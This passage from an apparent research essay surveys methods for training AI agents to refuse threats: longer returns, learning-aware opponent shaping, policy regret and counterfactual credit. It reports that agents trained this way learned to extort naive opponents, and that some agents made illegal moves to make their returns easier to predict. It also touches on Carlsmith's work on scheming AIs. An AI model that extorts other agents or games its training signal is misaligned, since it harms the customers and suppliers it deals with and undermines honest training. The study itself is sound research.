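The gains within three attempts are 11.8, 19.3 and 13.9 percentage points. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two.) The first-attempt columns are more interesting for deterrence. On MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer model did worse than the ordinary one on the first attempt and made up for it later. Training had taught it to accept an early loss for a later gain, which an agent would also have to learn to refuse threats.

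LaMer's settings would still teach an agent to pay in the worked example. Its boundary discount of 0.6 is below the 0.79 needed for refusing to be better. Its three episodes are also too few, because even with no discount, refusing is better only if at least four later episodes count towards the return, and LaMer includes at most two. Raising the discount is easy, and Jiang and colleagues found that the best value depended on the task, at about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop and about 0.9 for MineSweeper. Adding episodes takes more time because they have to run one after another. Even with three, training took about twice as long as ordinary training.

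A bigger difference is that LaMer starts each attempt from the same state, and only the model's own notes carry over. If a developer added threats to LaMer, the second episode would contain a threat just as often after a refusal as after a payment, so the refusal would still earn no credit. The training environment also has to keep a record of the agent's behaviour and let the threateners act on it.

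In such an environment, the usual comparison between attempts would work. Training would run several series of episodes from the same starting threat, and each series would have its own threateners. A series that began with a refusal would contain fewer threats than one that began with a payment, and would score better if it was long enough. Each series would keep the benefit of its own refusals, so the benefit would not cancel out the way it does when parallel copies share it.

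*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to games against opponents. It also uses three episodes with written reflections, and discount factors of 0.95 within episodes and 0.6 between them, but it rewards each episode for its improvement on the previous one. If the results of the three episodes are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂. These add up to R₃, so the overall objective is the result of the last episode.

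The return for an action then has two parts. One is the reward at the end of the current episode, discounted by 0.95 for each remaining step. The other is the sum of the full returns of the later episodes, discounted by 0.6 for the next episode and 0.36 for the one after. The second episode's return already includes part of the third's, so the third episode counts twice. Leaving out the discount within episodes, an action in the first episode has the return

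0.4R₁ − 0.12R₂ + 0.72R₃.

For threats, the stated objective and the discounted return favour different actions. Under the objective, only the last episode matters, so an agent would refuse in the first two however much harm the threatener could do. The discounted return includes part of that harm. In the worked example, refusing in the first episode gives a return about 1.5 lower than paying, assuming the agent pays any later threats. So an agent trained on these returns would still learn to pay.

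The improvement-based reward worked well as intended. By the final episode, the model succeeded in 100% of WebShop tests, compared with 79.7% for the best competing method. At tic-tac-toe, it succeeded 67.2% of the time against a strong search program, compared with 60.2% for LaMer. Its opponents came from a pool of fixed strategies, and the model had to work out which one it was facing. But these opponents could not be deterred, because they played the same way whatever the model had done last time.

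LaMer and MAGE show that language models can learn to give up reward in one episode for the sake of a later one, and that ordinary policy gradient methods are enough to teach them this, though neither studied threats.

### Returns that include another agent's learning

Deterrence works by changing what threateners do. Learning-aware training addresses this directly by giving an agent returns that reflect how its behaviour changes what other agents learn.

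Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, distinguish two kinds of agent. A naive agent learns in the ordinary way, updating its policy after every batch of games and treating the other player as a fixed part of its environment. A learning-aware agent plays through a series of these batches before updating, and its return covers the whole series. If its action in an early game teaches the naive agent to behave differently, the rewards from later games count towards that action.

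Naive agents learn from several games at once, which complicates the credit. If the naive agent plays B games in parallel, an action in one of them slightly changes its next update, and the update affects all B games. The formula that Meulemans and colleagues derived therefore scores an action by

(1/B) × (remaining reward in the same game) + (1/B) × (reward in later games, summed over all B).

This formula restores the credit that comparing parallel copies cancels. In the earlier example, a refusal lowered the refuser's reward by 7 and added 4 to the reward of each of the four copies. If the benefit arrived in the next round of games, the formula would score refusing (−7 + 16)/4 = 2.25 above paying, whereas comparing rewards within the group scored it 7 below. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a group of agents without this adjustment, the agents ended up defecting against one another.

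Their main test was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this version, both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Two naive learners who play it repeatedly usually end up defecting. A learning-aware agent did much better against a naive one. It behaved well enough early in the series to teach the naive agent to cooperate, then took advantage of the naive agent's cooperation towards the end.

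They also tried a game with something closer to an attack. Two players gather apples, which grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river, and each player can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents influenced naive ones to zap less and clean more. This is probably the closest any of these experiments come to deterrence, because an agent with a longer return reduced the rate of hostile acts against it. However, the experiment does not isolate how the agent reduced them, and the zaps came with no demands.

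Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Google's small Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They played series of five episodes of 20 rounds each. One player, the naive learner, updated after every episode to maximise its reward in that episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five, to maximise its total reward.

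In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 3, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 4 while the cooperator got nothing. Two naive learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1.00 each per round. A shaper facing a naive learner earned 3.96 per round, while the learner earned 0.10. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least 1.

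Garcia Segura and colleagues also used Chicken, which resembles a threat more closely. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both lose badly (5 each). Two naive learners earned 2.00 on average, and which of them swerved varied between runs. The shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. Early in training the shaper almost stopped swerving, and the opponent learned to give way.

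So the agent with the longer return in effect extorted the agent with the ordinary return. This supports Christiano's claim that ordinary learners are easy to exploit. It also shows that a longer return can capture influence over another learner, even in a small language model and over only five episodes.

Earlier methods pursued the same goal in more complicated ways. LOLA (2018) calculated how the agent's policy would affect an opponent's next learning step, which required knowing how the opponent learned. M-FOS (2022) dropped that requirement and treated the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), agents trained with M-FOS rediscovered extortion strategies for the prisoner's dilemma that theorists had identified only about a decade earlier.

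The return can also include an opponent's adaptation if that adaptation happens within a single episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds each. Half the time, an agent played another learning agent. The rest of the time, it played a simple program with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating that depended only on the previous round. The agents were small neural networks that could use the whole history of the game, and they were not told which kind of opponent they had.

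Because opponents varied so much, the agents learned to infer the other player's behavior during the game and adjust to it. This adjustment replaced the naive learner's updates between episodes, so an agent's return included its effect on how the other player adapted, without extending past a reset. Agents trained this way with either of two learning algorithms ended up cooperating with each other.

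Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. When they told agents at the start who their opponents were, so that there was nothing to work out, the agents fell into mutual defection. The same happened when they trained learning agents only against one another, without the simple programs.

For threats, this suggests making episodes long enough to include a threatener's whole reaction to a refusal. A customer service agent might deal with the same extortionist several times within one episode and get credit for refusing early. That would credit the agent for its effect on a threatener who returns, but not on one who learns about the refusal from somebody else and never makes contact.

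### Credit for influence also teaches extortion

An agent that gets credit for changing other agents' behaviour can learn that refusing demands makes others stop threatening it, but it may also learn that threatening others makes them give in. ShapeLLM's shaper was in effect a successful extortionist, and nothing in its training distinguished extortion from defence. Lengthening the return to make an agent resist threats might therefore also teach it to extort others.

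Weis and colleagues answer this, building on earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues. They first trained an agent against the simple programs until it could adapt well, then froze it and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one and took a larger share of the rewards. Finally, they took two agents that had both learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each agent pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. On this account, extortion is a stage that learners pass through when their opponents can extort them too.

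This result is real, but it depends on the conditions. In the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, learning-aware agents reached cooperation only when their group also included naive agents to extort, and otherwise never left mutual defection. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, pairs of extortionists trained with the more standard of two learning algorithms first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into defection, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

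Looking further ahead can also make outcomes worse. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many of the opponent's learning steps LOLA took into account. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they considered only a few steps, but when they considered many, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. The longer view stopped making the outcome worse once the researchers added a term that accounted for the opponent's current policy.

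The answer also depends on both sides having the same ability. In the mixed groups, learning-aware agents kept exploiting naive agents even after they had stopped exploiting one another. A company's agent with a longer return would deal with customers and suppliers whose agents do not have one, and mutual extortion would not protect those customers and suppliers.

The prisoner's dilemma is also an imperfect model of a threat. Both players gain when they both cooperate, so two agents that push each other towards cooperation both benefit. With a threat, the good outcome for the target is that the threat is never made, which gives the threatener nothing. We don't know whether two agents with long returns would reach that outcome, because none of these experiments included an agent that decides whether to make a threat.

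Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, provide evidence on what happens when an extortionist meets an agent that doesn't give way. Their method, DUOS, trains a rule for updating a policy from experience, rather than the policy itself, and scores the rule by the agent's rewards over a lifetime of 100 matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule behaved much like the other learning-aware methods. After 50 matches against a naive learner, the DUOS agent was cooperating in 16% of rounds and the naive learner in 93%. When two DUOS agents played each other, they cooperated almost all the time by the end.

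Lee and colleagues then used the same rule, without further training, to play Chicken against agents trained with M-FOS and a similar method called SHAPER. Those agents had trained only against naive learners, and they went straight. The DUOS agent did not give way either, so the two sides mostly crashed. In this version a crash scores 0 and swerving against a driver who goes straight scores 1, so the DUOS agent did worse by standing firm. Refusing is worth the loss only when the other side responds, and these opponents did not. The rule had learned from a different game, though, and one trained on Chicken itself scored higher in a tournament without SHAPER.

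A more promising defence was to train the rule against opponents that aimed only to exploit it. Lee and colleagues repeated this six times, adding each new exploiter to the pool of opponents. In matching pennies, where one player wins what the other loses, this reduced the amount an exploiter could win from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. A developer could similarly use simulated extortionists, training the agent as a target as well as a potential extortionist.

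### Noise in longer returns

A return that covers more episodes includes more chance events unrelated to the action it is meant to score. Whether this matters depends mainly on how the threateners keep their records.

If threateners remember only the last threat, the signal is strong. At a boundary discount of 0.9, refusing would return about 7 more than paying for an agent that normally pays. The returns would have a standard deviation of about 7 after a refusal and 2.5 after a payment, so about ten examples of each would reveal the difference. The agent has to refuse sometimes to produce those examples, and if it refuses 1% of the time, ten refusals take about a thousand threats.

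The signal is much weaker when threateners look at the last 100 threats. In the earlier calculation, an extra refusal had a net benefit of about 4.5, spread over 235 episodes. Over that many episodes, total losses vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 60, so detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,500 returns after a refusal and as many after a payment. Large training runs include far more episodes than that, but the agent's policy keeps changing while the evidence accumulates. A longer return could therefore in principle recover the signal that Christiano considered out of reach, but only with a great deal of data.

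Longer returns caused problems even over five episodes. Many learning algorithms use a value function, trained to predict the return from each point, as the baseline. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that this training was much harder for the shaper than for the naive learner, because the shaper's returns ranged from the total of a whole series at the beginning to a single reward at the end. At first the prediction errors outweighed the signal for improving the policy. Some agents even learned to make illegal moves because that made their returns easier to predict. Cutting the weight of the prediction errors, in most cases from 0.2 to 0.001, fixed the problem.

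Other methods aim to find the part of a long return that an action caused. Zhang describes one called RUDDER, which trains a model to predict the final return from what has happened so far and gives credit to the steps at which the prediction changes. If the model had learned that refusals lead to quieter periods, its predicted return would rise as soon as the agent refused, and the refusal would receive the credit without the noise of the next 200 episodes. Hindsight credit assignment instead estimates which earlier actions are more likely given an outcome. Both methods can assign credit more precisely, but they have to learn the link between refusals and later threats from the same noisy data, and they need returns that include those threats.

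### The return must outlast the threatener's memory

The figure of 0.79 applies when a refusal has its whole effect on the next episode. If the effect is spread out over later episodes, the return has to include more of them. For an agent that pays half the time and faces threateners with a 100-threat record, a refusal is worthwhile only if the boundary discount is above about 0.995. A series of three episodes would include less than 1% of the benefit.

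When threateners judge an agent by its responses to a set number of recent threats, rather than over a set number of days, deterring threats also keeps each refusal on the record longer. An agent that receives a threat in 5% of episodes takes about 2,000 episodes to fill a record of 100 threats. The better the agent deters threats, the longer the return must be to include a refusal's full effect.

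A series of fixed length has a further problem at its end. In the worked example with threateners who remember only the last threat, and no discount, the best policy is to refuse until the last four episodes and then pay, because too few episodes remain for the benefits of a refusal to make up for the immediate loss. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained similarly cooperated early in a series and exploited their opponents towards the end. An agent that could tell where it was in the series would learn to pay near the end, and might do the same in deployment whenever a situation looked like the end of a series.

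Ending each series at a random point would prevent this, since the agent could never know that it was in the last episode. If the chance of continuing is the same after every episode, it acts as a boundary discount, and the threshold of 0.79 applies again. Series would then have to be long on average, and their episodes would have to run in order. Developers can run many series in parallel, so this would mostly add waiting time, but a series of several hundred episodes is far longer than the three or five episodes that these experiments used.

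How long the return must be depends on facts about threateners that training cannot supply. A developer could choose a boundary discount of 0.9 and simulate threateners who forget after a few episodes, and the agent would learn to refuse. If real threateners kept records for years, the same discount could be too low to make refusing worthwhile. If an opponent has unlimited memory and one early payment permanently decides how it treats the agent, a learner that tries paying even once can lose more than any later refusals will recover.

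## The view that the comparison must change

A longer return credits a refusal only if it covers the later drop in threats and that drop can be distinguished from chance. Other researchers think the problem is what training compares the agent's behaviour with. The benefit of refusing is the difference between a world where the agent refuses and draws few threats and one where it gives in and draws many. These researchers argue that training should score each policy against the threats that policy draws, whereas ordinary training scores every alternative against the threats the current policy drew.

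Scoring whole policies does not show which refusal led to a quiet month. This loses some detail, but it makes the problem easier because nobody has to find that refusal.

The two views often agree. If threateners respond to past actions, and each long series of episodes has its own threateners, then comparing a series in which the agent refuses with one in which it pays already shows how each choice affects later threats. The views disagree when a threatener tests a copy of the agent, sees that it refuses, and never contacts the agent itself. The agent then has no threat to refuse, so no return, however long, includes a refusal to credit, even though the refusing policy draws fewer threats than the paying one.

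### External regret and policy regret

Online learning is the study of programs that choose repeatedly and learn from the results. Its usual measure of performance is regret, the gap between the learner's total loss and the loss of some benchmark. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the standard benchmark makes little sense when the other side reacts to the learner.

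Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. External regret, the standard measure, is

Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y).

The second sum replaces only the current action with y and leaves the history as it was. Arora and his co-authors describe this as a situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's original actions while the learner somehow manages to "secretly play" different ones. Policy regret replaces the history too:

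Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The benchmark is now the loss the learner would have suffered if it had played y from the start and the opponent had responded to that.

In the worked example, an agent that always pays loses 2,400 over 1,000 episodes. Refusing the same 800 threats would have cost 8,000, so paying was the best fixed action and external regret is zero. But an agent that had refused from the start would have lost only 500, so policy regret is 1,900.

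| Behaviour over 1,000 episodes | Threats | Loss | Loss from the other action, same threats | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 800 | 2,400 | 8,000 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Always refuse | 50 | 500 | 150 | 350 | 0 |

The second row is just as much a problem for the standard measure. The refusing agent has the better result, but its external regret is 350 because it could have saved 7 on each of its 50 threats by paying. A learner trying to reduce its external regret would start paying.

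Paying also makes refusing look worse than it is. Refusing costs 350 more than paying over the 50 threats the refusing agent receives, and 5,600 more over the 800 the paying agent receives. Arora and his co-authors warned more generally that an algorithm can achieve low regret by finding an action that provokes the opponent into punishing every alternative equally. They wrote that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

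External regret is a sensible measure when the opponent's behaviour does not depend on the learner's. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) describe a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. A learner that does about as well as the best fixed move will exploit this opponent, whereas one that picks its moves at random will only break even. Ordinary training similarly treats threats as a pattern to play well against.

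*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that reducing policy regret does not always reduce external regret, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding measure. In its example, the opponent gives the learner 1/2 for repeating an action it has just played twice, 1 for switching away from that action, and nothing if its previous two actions differed. The best plan is never to switch, but a learner that follows it could have earned 1 instead of 1/2 in every round by switching just that once, so its external regret grows without limit. Any learner that does well on one measure against this opponent does badly on the other. A refusing agent is in the same position, since it could always save 7 by paying just this once.

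More hopefully, they proved that if both players use stable learning algorithms with low external regret, both have low policy regret too. An algorithm is stable if changing a few of the other player's moves hardly alters what it does next. Several standard algorithms are stable in this sense.

This theorem offers limited reassurance about threats because its benchmark replaces only the agent's last m actions, where m is small compared with the number of rounds. A stable threatener would barely react to so few changes, so they would produce little deterrence for the benchmark to leave out. A thousand refusals in a row could still change the behaviour of a slow-learning threatener, but the theorem does not count that gain.

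### How much an agent can learn about an opponent that reacts

Policy regret is the right score for the worked example, but a short proof in the 2012 paper by Arora and colleagues shows that no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. To apply the proof to threats, suppose an extortionist looks only at the agent's first response. If the agent pays, the extortionist threatens it in every later episode, and if it refuses, the extortionist never returns. An agent that pays the first time with probability p then has an average policy regret proportional to p times the number of episodes. An agent that always refuses the first time avoids these later threats, but it would do just as badly against an extortionist with the opposite rule. External regret is zero throughout, because the agent's later responses make no difference.

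Low policy regret becomes achievable if we assume that the opponent remembers only the last m actions. The learner can then choose an action, repeat it for a batch of more than m rounds, and update only on the batch's average loss. The first m rounds of a batch still reflect the previous action, but the rest show how the opponent responds to the new one. Arora and his co-authors proved that batching in this way turns any algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret. When the learner has a fixed set of actions, policy regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

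Whether refusing looks better than paying depends on the length of the batch. Suppose that the threateners in the worked example look at the last 100 threats, and that an agent which has always paid switches to refusing. It needs 100 refusals to clear its record, which takes about 360 episodes. Over those episodes it loses 1,000, compared with about 865 if it had kept paying, and its total loss becomes the smaller one only after about 430 episodes. A developer who compared batches of 200 episodes would see refusing lose about 830 and paying lose about 480, and would choose paying. With batches of 1,000 episodes, refusing would lose about 1,320 and paying about 2,400, so the developer would choose refusing.

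Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended the analysis to reinforcement learning, in which each episode has several steps and the situation changes as the players act. Their opponent chooses its behaviour for each episode in response to the learner's policies, including the current one. They obtained a series of limits:

- If the opponent has unlimited memory, policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes T, so the average shortfall never shrinks.
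- If the opponent has no memory but can change its way of responding arbitrarily from one episode to the next, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.
- If the opponent has a limited memory and a fixed way of responding, the learner may still have to try every policy it could adopt.

The last limit arises because the opponent could respond quite differently to two nearly identical policies, so the response to one gives no information about the other. An agent that chooses between paying and refusing in each of 20 kinds of situation has 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. The limit matters less to a developer who only wants to compare "always pay" with "always refuse", because trying two policies doesn't take long.

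To do better with many policies, Nguyen-Tang and Arora assumed that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two policies act alike in a given situation, the opponent treats them alike in that situation. Their algorithms then keep policy regret proportional to √T, apart from slowly growing factors, so a hundred times as many episodes cut the average shortfall per episode to about a tenth.

The definition creates a problem for threats, though. A threatener normally moves first, and the agent then decides whether to pay. An agent that always pays and one that always refuses act identically until the threat arrives, so a consistent threatener would have to threaten both equally often, and nobody could deter it.

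The guarantee covers deterrence only if both decisions occur in the same step of the modeled episode, with the agent choosing a standing rule ("pay if threatened" or "refuse if threatened") while the threatener chooses whether to threaten. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also allow for opponents that are only roughly consistent, but this adds a regret term proportional to T. Threat rates of 5% and 80% are much too far apart for that version to help.

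Liu and his co-authors showed that seeing the opponent's policy after every episode helps greatly with external regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that it gives no general advantage for policy regret. Knowing how a threatener treated an agent that paid does not reveal how it would have treated one that refused.

### Hidden records and fading memories

An agent usually cannot see a threatener's records, or even tell whether a threatener is watching. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies learners that receive only partial signals about their situation. One of its motivating examples is a security system facing attackers who probe its defences and adapt.

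The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, including models of how the opponent responds. It picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models and plays it for a whole epoch, or block of episodes. It discards the first m − 1 episodes of the epoch while the opponent adjusts, then collects data for up to 2 episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on. If the data contradict the favourable model, the epoch ends early. For example, if the model predicts that refusing will stop the threats, the agent refuses consistently for long enough to find out, and drops the model if the threats keep arriving. Arora showed that without this early stop, a learner could stick with a bad policy for a number of episodes proportional to T.

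Policy regret again grows in proportion to √T, apart from slowly growing factors. Arora also proved that no algorithm can beat that rate, even when the opponent never reacts. The square root therefore comes from the difficulty of finding the best of several options when results are noisy, and opponents that react add to the regret in other ways.

One extension covers opponents whose memory fades gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff. After every episode, the opponent keeps a fixed share of its old impression of the learner and replaces the rest with an impression of the latest policy. The learner must then discard more episodes at the start of each epoch, specifically ln(2T) divided by the share the opponent replaces, where T is the total number of episodes. If T is one million, the learner must discard about 146 episodes per epoch when a threatener replaces 10% of its impression each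 time, and about 1,450 when it replaces 1%.

The results rest on assumptions that some threateners would satisfy and others would not.

| Assumption | A threatener that fits | A threatener that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Limited or fading memory | Judges an agent by its recent behaviour | Keeps a permanent list of those who have paid |
| Fixed way of responding | Treats the same record the same way every time | Changes its rules as members join and leave |
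| Consistent response | Lets refusals of ransom demands affect only ransom demands | Gives up on blackmail too after hearing about them |
| Smooth response | Threatens slightly more often if payment is slightly more likely | Threatens only agents that pay more than half the time |
| Informative signals | Leaves traces that show what is going on within a few steps | Runs a smear campaign that looks like unhappy customers |

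Arora assumes a smooth response instead of a consistent one. In the worked example, the threat rate rises by 0.75 for each unit of c, which is smooth enough if the threat and the reply again belong to the same step. If the reply comes later, the same difficulty returns, because Arora's condition also ties the opponent's behaviour at each step to the learner's expected action at that step.

These theorems concern what a learner could work out from its data, and the algorithms are far from practical training methods. Neither paper accounts for computing time, and one step in Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithms goes through every policy the learner could adopt. It is easier to apply the general lesson that a learner has to keep its policy unchanged until the opponent has adjusted, and then score the policy on what happens next.

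### Retraining in an environment that reacts

Performative reinforcement learning starts from the same observation. In its terms, the stable policy in the worked example is to always pay, and the optimal policy is to always refuse. A stable policy resembles what decision theorists call a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best to someone who has settled on it.

Most research in this field aims at stable policies, because a simple procedure called repeated retraining often finds them. The learner deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, finds the best policy for the new environment, and repeats. Mandal and colleagues proved that the procedure converges if the environment's reaction is weak enough compared with a penalty term that keeps the policy from changing too sharply.

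In the worked example, repeated retraining quickly leads the agent to pay. If the agent begins by refusing, threats are rare, and paying the few that arrive costs less than refusing them, so the retrained agent pays. The threat rate then rises to 80%, but paying each threat is still cheaper than refusing it, so the next round of retraining changes nothing. The agent has moved from the best policy to one that loses nearly five times as much, although each step was correct for the environment at the time.

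The entropy bonus that Chen and Huang add to the score does not change this. With the bonus of 2.625 used earlier, a repeatedly retrained learner settles at paying about 87% of threats and loses about 2.75 per episode, compared with 1.06 for a learner that follows the full gradient.

Waiting for the environment to react before retraining does not help either. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) considers environments that adjust slowly, as users of an online platform do when its behaviour changes. Some of its methods deploy the same policy several times before retraining, and one combines data from several deployments. In simulations, the combined method converged faster than the older ones. But all these methods aim at a stable policy, because each round of retraining treats the latest environment as fixed. Waiting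 would give threateners time to react to an agent that pays, and the retrained agent would learn to deal with the threats it had attracted.

### Perturb, deploy and compare

Unlike repeated retraining, Chen and Huang's algorithm always scores a policy in the environment that the policy itself produces.

1. Pick a random small change to the current policy. The change raises the probability of some actions and lowers that of others by the same amount, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.
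2. Deploy one policy with the change added and another with the change subtracted. Measure how well each does once the environment has responded to it.
3. Repeat for many random changes and combine the results into an estimate of the gradient.
4. Find the policy that strongly favours the action with the best estimate in each situation, while keeping a small minimum probability for every other action. Move part of the way towards it and start again.

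The estimate in step 3 is

g = [S(A − 1) / 2Nδ] × Σ [V(π + δuᵢ) − V(π − δuᵢ)] × uᵢ,

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, N the number of random changes, uᵢ the direction of each change, δ its size, and V the score of a policy in its own environment. The formula contains no term for how threateners respond. Their response affects the two scores, and the learner only has to measure the difference between them.

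Suppose an agent pays half the time. A version that pays 55% of threats would lose about 2.84 per episode once its record reflected that rate, and a version that pays 45% would lose about 2.65. The difference of 0.19 for a change of 0.1 in the payment rate gives a slope of 1.9 in favour of refusing. This matches the total gradient worked out earlier, including the frequency term.

Losses vary so much between episodes that detecting a difference of 0.19 with reasonable confidence takes about 3,400 episodes of each version, after each record has settled. Chen and Huang proved that the number of policy evaluations grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so halving the error takes at least sixteen times as many evaluations, each of which must also be more precise.

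Comparing policies that are further apart takes far fewer episodes. The difference between always paying and always refusing is 1.9 per episode, and a few dozen episodes of each would usually reveal it. Most of the time would be spent waiting for the records to settle. A large change also avoids the problem that, above c ≈ 0.68, small steps towards refusing increase the loss. However, an agent that makes many kinds of decision has too many distant policies to try them all, which is why methods such as Chen and Huang's move in small steps.

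Their guarantee also requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that the bonus for randomness be large enough compared with that response, and that every situation arise with some minimum frequency whatever the agent does. The last condition holds in the worked example because 5% of episodes contain a threat even if the agent always refuses. If refusing deterred every threat, the agent would never face the situation in which it has to refuse, and the proof would no longer apply. The minimum also affects how large the bonus must be, so the guarantee weakens as deterrence becomes more effective.

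In a small simulation, Chen and Huang's method scored better than repeated retraining, with or without the bonus. They didn't test it on a language model, and nobody appears to have tried it with threateners. A company could still follow the same steps by hand, using two versions of its agent and two sets of accounts, as long as outsiders could tell the versions apart.

### Counterfactual credit between agents

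Researchers who train teams of agents have long used comparisons between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. When a team shares one reward, each agent's contribution is hard to see. A difference reward measures it by subtracting the team's result when a default action replaces the agent's own:

difference reward = (team's actual result) − (team's result with the default action).

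A related method, COMA, replaces the single default with an average over all the actions the agent might have taken. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language models, comparing the team's result with the result when one agent is absent. This often improved the mathematical reasoning of pairs of models, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

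The standard versions of these methods hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains, although the methods look well suited to deterrence. In the earlier example, four copies of an agent each face a threat. Three pay and lose 3 each, and one refuses and loses 10. The refusal then raises each copy's reward by 4, so the group's total reward is −3. The comparison replaces the refusal with a payment.

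| What the comparison assumes | Group total if the refuser had paid | Credit for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Threateners behave as they did | +4 | −7 |
| Threateners respond to the payment | −12 | +9 |

In the first row, the comparison removes the refusal but keeps its benefit to the group, so the credit includes only the immediate loss of 7. In the second row, the comparison removes the benefit too, and the credit is 16 − 7 = 9. The rows use the same formula and differ only in whether the comparison reruns the threateners' decisions.

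Some methods, such as causal-influence rewards, do measure how one agent changes another's behaviour, by comparing how alternative actions affect what the other agent does next. Such a reward would reflect both that refusing discourages threateners and that paying encourages them, so it would have to account for whether the change helped or harmed the agent.

A method's treatment of luck can also hide deterrence. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, aim to separate an agent's skill from its luck. In their test problem, the agent's first move leads to one of two branches. On one, the last move decides the reward, and on the other, a coin flip does. Their method replays the episode with some actions changed and everything else, including chance events, held the same wherever possible. It correctly gives the last move no credit on the coin-flip branch.

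In their model, however, chance alone determines the first situation in an episode, so a threat at the start counts as bad luck and a quiet start as good luck. The agent's earlier refusals get no credit for the quiet start. Li and his co-authors also prove that their method leaves the best policy unchanged. This is normally a virtue, but when the return ends at the reset, the best policy is to pay, with or without their method.

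The obvious remedy is to rerun the threatener, and Zhang notes that difference rewards always require either rerunning the environment or having a model of it. Rerunning has become easier for teams of language models. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that a written log can contain all the information such a team has, so a developer can go back to any point, change one message and run the rest again, including the other agents' replies. If a simulated threatener is another language model, the rerun can include its decision about whom to threaten.

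*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) makes these comparisons less noisy by using the same random events in both runs. In the worked example, one random number would determine whether a threat arrives and another whether the agent pays, and both versions would use the same two numbers. Comparing the 55% and 45% payers would then take about 620 pairs of episodes instead of 3,400 episodes of each. The method assumes that the agent's tools are deterministic or that their outputs come from a stored copy. Stored outputs are a risk with threats, because a stored threat arrives in both runs regardless of the agent's policy. The developer would have to store the random numbers instead and let the simulated threatener decide in each run whether to make a threat.

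A developer cannot rewind a real extortionist in this way, so any such credit depends on a model of the threatener. The refusal in the four-copy example would earn +9 if the simulated threateners respond to the agent's record as assumed there, but −7 if they ignore it. The agent would learn opposite policies in the two cases, even though the training method would work correctly in both.

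## The view that selection outside the episode already supplies the credit

On one view, ordinary training may already supply some of the missing credit, even if developers don't deliberately change the training signal by lengthening the return or comparing two deployed versions of an agent. Developers usually train several models side by side, copy the better ones over the worse ones, test the survivors and choose which to release. Outer selection is any such process that picks among trained models by their performance across many episodes. The comparison includes quiet episodes, so a refusing agent could come out ahead even if every individual update pushed it towards paying.

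### How long an episode really is

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that the developer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to care about results. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no update to the model depended on anything later. It may be much shorter, and what the developer calls an episode does not determine its length.

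Language models learn by predicting the next token, but in the standard design, the work a model does on one token can also help it predict later tokens, and training rewards this. Training can therefore make a model prepare for later predictions, even if someone calls each prediction a separate episode.

Carlsmith's main example is an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developer calls each day an episode. If training still pushes the agent to give the 10 away, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

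Ordinary policy gradient training appears to push the agent to take the 1. After a generous predecessor, the agent chooses between rewards of 11 and 10, and after a selfish one, between 1 and 0. Taking the 1 earns more in both cases, so the update reinforces that action without reinforcing the policy that led to a good day. Carlsmith compares this to causal decision theory.

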